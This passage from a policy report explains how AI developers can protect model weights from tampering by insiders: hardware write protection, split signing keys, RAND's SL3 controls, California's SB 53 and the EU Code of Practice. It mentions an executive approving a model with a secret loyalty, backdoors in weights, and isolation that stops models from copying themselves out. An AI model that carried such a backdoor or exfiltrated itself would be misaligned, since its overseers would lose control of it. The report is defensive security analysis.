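The developer can reduce its dependence on the vendor by requiring both companies' signatures to install firmware and by running the key service itself. A vendor's employee would usually know less than the developer's staff about which server runs which model, and so would find a targeted attack harder. But a flaw in a widely used chip could affect many developers at once, while a dishonest administrator usually threatens only one.

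### Lost keys

If the holders lose a signing key, the approved weights remain readable and servers can keep loading them until the approval expires. The developer cannot approve anything new until it installs another verification key. If the old verification key is fixed in fuses with no spare, the developer may have to replace the hardware. Losing the only key that decrypts the weights is much worse, because the model is lost unless another copy exists. Write protection does not require encryption, so a developer worried only about tampering can avoid this risk.

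Splitting the decryption key reduces the risk. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance of losing their share in a year, independently of the others, and any three shares recover the key. The developer loses the key only if at least three shares disappear:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.008%. For a model that cost 500 million dollars to train, the expected loss is about 39,000 dollars a year, compared with 10 million dollars if one person holds the only key. If recovery needed all five shares, the chance of losing the key would rise to 9.6%. These figures assume that the losses are independent, so the holders should not keep their shares in the same building or on the same model of token.

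### Entrenching whoever holds the keys

Hardware enforcement also protects the people who control enough keys against everyone else. For example, an executive who controls three of five keys could approve a model with a secret loyalty. On an ordinary server, an honest administrator who discovered this could replace the model. With hardware enforcement, the replacement would lack the necessary signatures, so the hardware would block it just as it would block a rogue engineer's change.

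The problem can also arise without a crime. A founder who leaves after a dispute might keep a key, or a new board might find that the old management's appointees can block every release. Giving each key an expiry date helps, but whoever appoints the next holder gains power over the scheme. Gekker and colleagues say that the choice of who generates, holds and replaces keys has significant policy implications and that designers must address it early.

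The best safeguard is to make stopping a model easier than approving one. If two key holders can shut the service down or return to the fallback, the two whom the executive does not control can act. Under the emergency rule described earlier, their decision lapses after a day unless a third holder agrees, so they have time to alert the board or a regulator but no lasting control. Key holders from outside the company offer more durable protection. A developer that gives every key to people who answer to one executive might be worse off with hardware write protection than without it.

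### How experts ranked the options

Gekker and colleagues, from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, tried to rank priorities for AI security as a whole. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work in each area.

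The paper converts the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the next one down. It then calculates cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

After the researchers merged similar projects, confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and the secure weight module ranked eighth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective projects. The table compares them with other projects from the paper.

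| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| National policy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Plans for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
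| Public collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects that the paper scores in full. Background checks, which also address insiders, score 24 times as high. This supports starting with the cheap options, but the scoring formula measures where an additional project would help most, not whether a developer should use a technology. It divides by the number of existing efforts because a new project adds less to a crowded field. But a developer benefits from existing products because it can buy them instead of inventing its own.

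The importance scores are also sensitive to individual votes. Confidential computing's score of 42.73 would result from eleven ratings, four of them 5s and seven 4s. In that case, changing one 5 to a 4 would lower the score to 34.5 and move the project from fourth place to ninth. The raters did agree more about confidential computing than about most projects, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

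Workshop participants were not asked specifically about insiders who change models. The paper justifies both hardware projects mainly by the danger of theft, so its ranking is only indirect evidence of their value for write protection. Three of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked whether the affiliation had influenced the recommendations. The conflict of interest mainly concerns audits and simulated attacks, which Irregular sells, and applies less to new chips.

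### RAND's Security Level 3

Secure weight modules are years away, but RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out a programme that a developer could begin now. Its 262 security controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. Developers can introduce the controls in stages. RAND's planning target for the whole programme is six to 12 months, but a company with old systems or few security staff might need longer.

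SL3 belongs to a five-level scheme from RAND's earlier work on theft. Nevo, who led that work, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that it dealt specifically with the confidentiality of weights, so a developer cannot assume that every control also prevents changes.

RAND adapted SL3's controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. Several entries in that catalogue concern modification directly:

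- SI-7 calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information.
- CM-5 restricts who may change a system, and an optional addition requires two people to authorise a change.
- CM-14 blocks the installation of components without a recognised signature.
- AU-9(1) puts audit logs on write-once media that hardware enforces.
- SC-51 requires hardware write protection for chosen firmware, with a procedure for authorised people to lift it and restore it afterwards.

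NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, and their catalogue has far more entries than SL3. A developer that adopts SL3 to prevent tampering should check that its plan covers each of these five functions and add any that are missing. It also has to apply them to the right things, since SC-51, for instance, protects firmware but not a system prompt in an ordinary database.

RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights to make theft or tampering less likely, but both threats listed alongside that control are forms of model theft.

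### What the law asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Large developers, to which the bill applies in full, are those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

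The words "internal … parties" mean that the rule covers a developer's own staff, but the clause mentions no hardware and sets no minimum standard. The developer chooses its own practices, but if its framework promises that three people must approve every change to the weights, the law requires it to keep that promise. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations. If an executive ordered an engineer to bypass the company's published controls, the engineer could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. This gives some support to a key holder who is reluctant to bypass the controls, but it does not stop one who is willing to do so.

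The clause covers only weights, which the law defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts. It therefore does not cover a system prompt or a classifier's threshold, and would not apply to an edit like the one to Grok. Developers may redact the published framework to protect their security or trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company has controls against insiders but not how those controls work.

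The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Unauthorised modification of weights counts in its own right as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found a backdoor before it had harmed anyone would not have to report it under that provision, even if other companies might have learned from it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

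Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its measures against insiders include background checks on people who could read or write unreleased weights, training in how to recognise insider threats, isolation that keeps models from copying themselves out, and checks for tampering in training data. Separately from these measures, the code lists hardware-based TEEs for weights in use, where appropriate. It encourages hardware protection more than SB 53 does but does not require it, because signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim.

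### What AI companies have published

Gekker and colleagues say that leading AI companies have independently concluded that confidential computing is essential for protecting their most capable models. The table separates the companies' published positions from systems that are running or being built.

| Company | Published position | Running or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A call to extend trusted computing to AI processors | A project with Microsoft to bring confidential computing to models in public use |
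| Anthropic | Design principles for confidential computing, written with Pattern Labs | A similar project with Amazon |
| Google | A safety framework that specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models | Titan chips, which check firmware in Google's data centres |

Only Google's position, of the three published, is part of a policy on how the company will protect its own models. OpenAI's is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic's paper explains how to build such a system without committing the company to use it everywhere. The projects with Microsoft and Amazon are more concrete, but Gekker and colleagues describe them as work in progress and warn of a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use.

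These efforts also concentrate on finished models. Gekker and colleagues say that confidential computing work has focused mainly on answering users' requests, although training involves equally sensitive data and checkpoints. They suggest extending it to fine-tuning and the initial training run. In both cases, the main purpose is to keep the weights and data secret. A company could fully achieve that and still let an authorised engineer load altered weights.

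Google's Titan is the clearest example of hardware that already restricts a company's own staff, but it protects only the code that starts a server. To give model weights the same protection, Google would have to extend Titan's chain of checks to the program that loads them.
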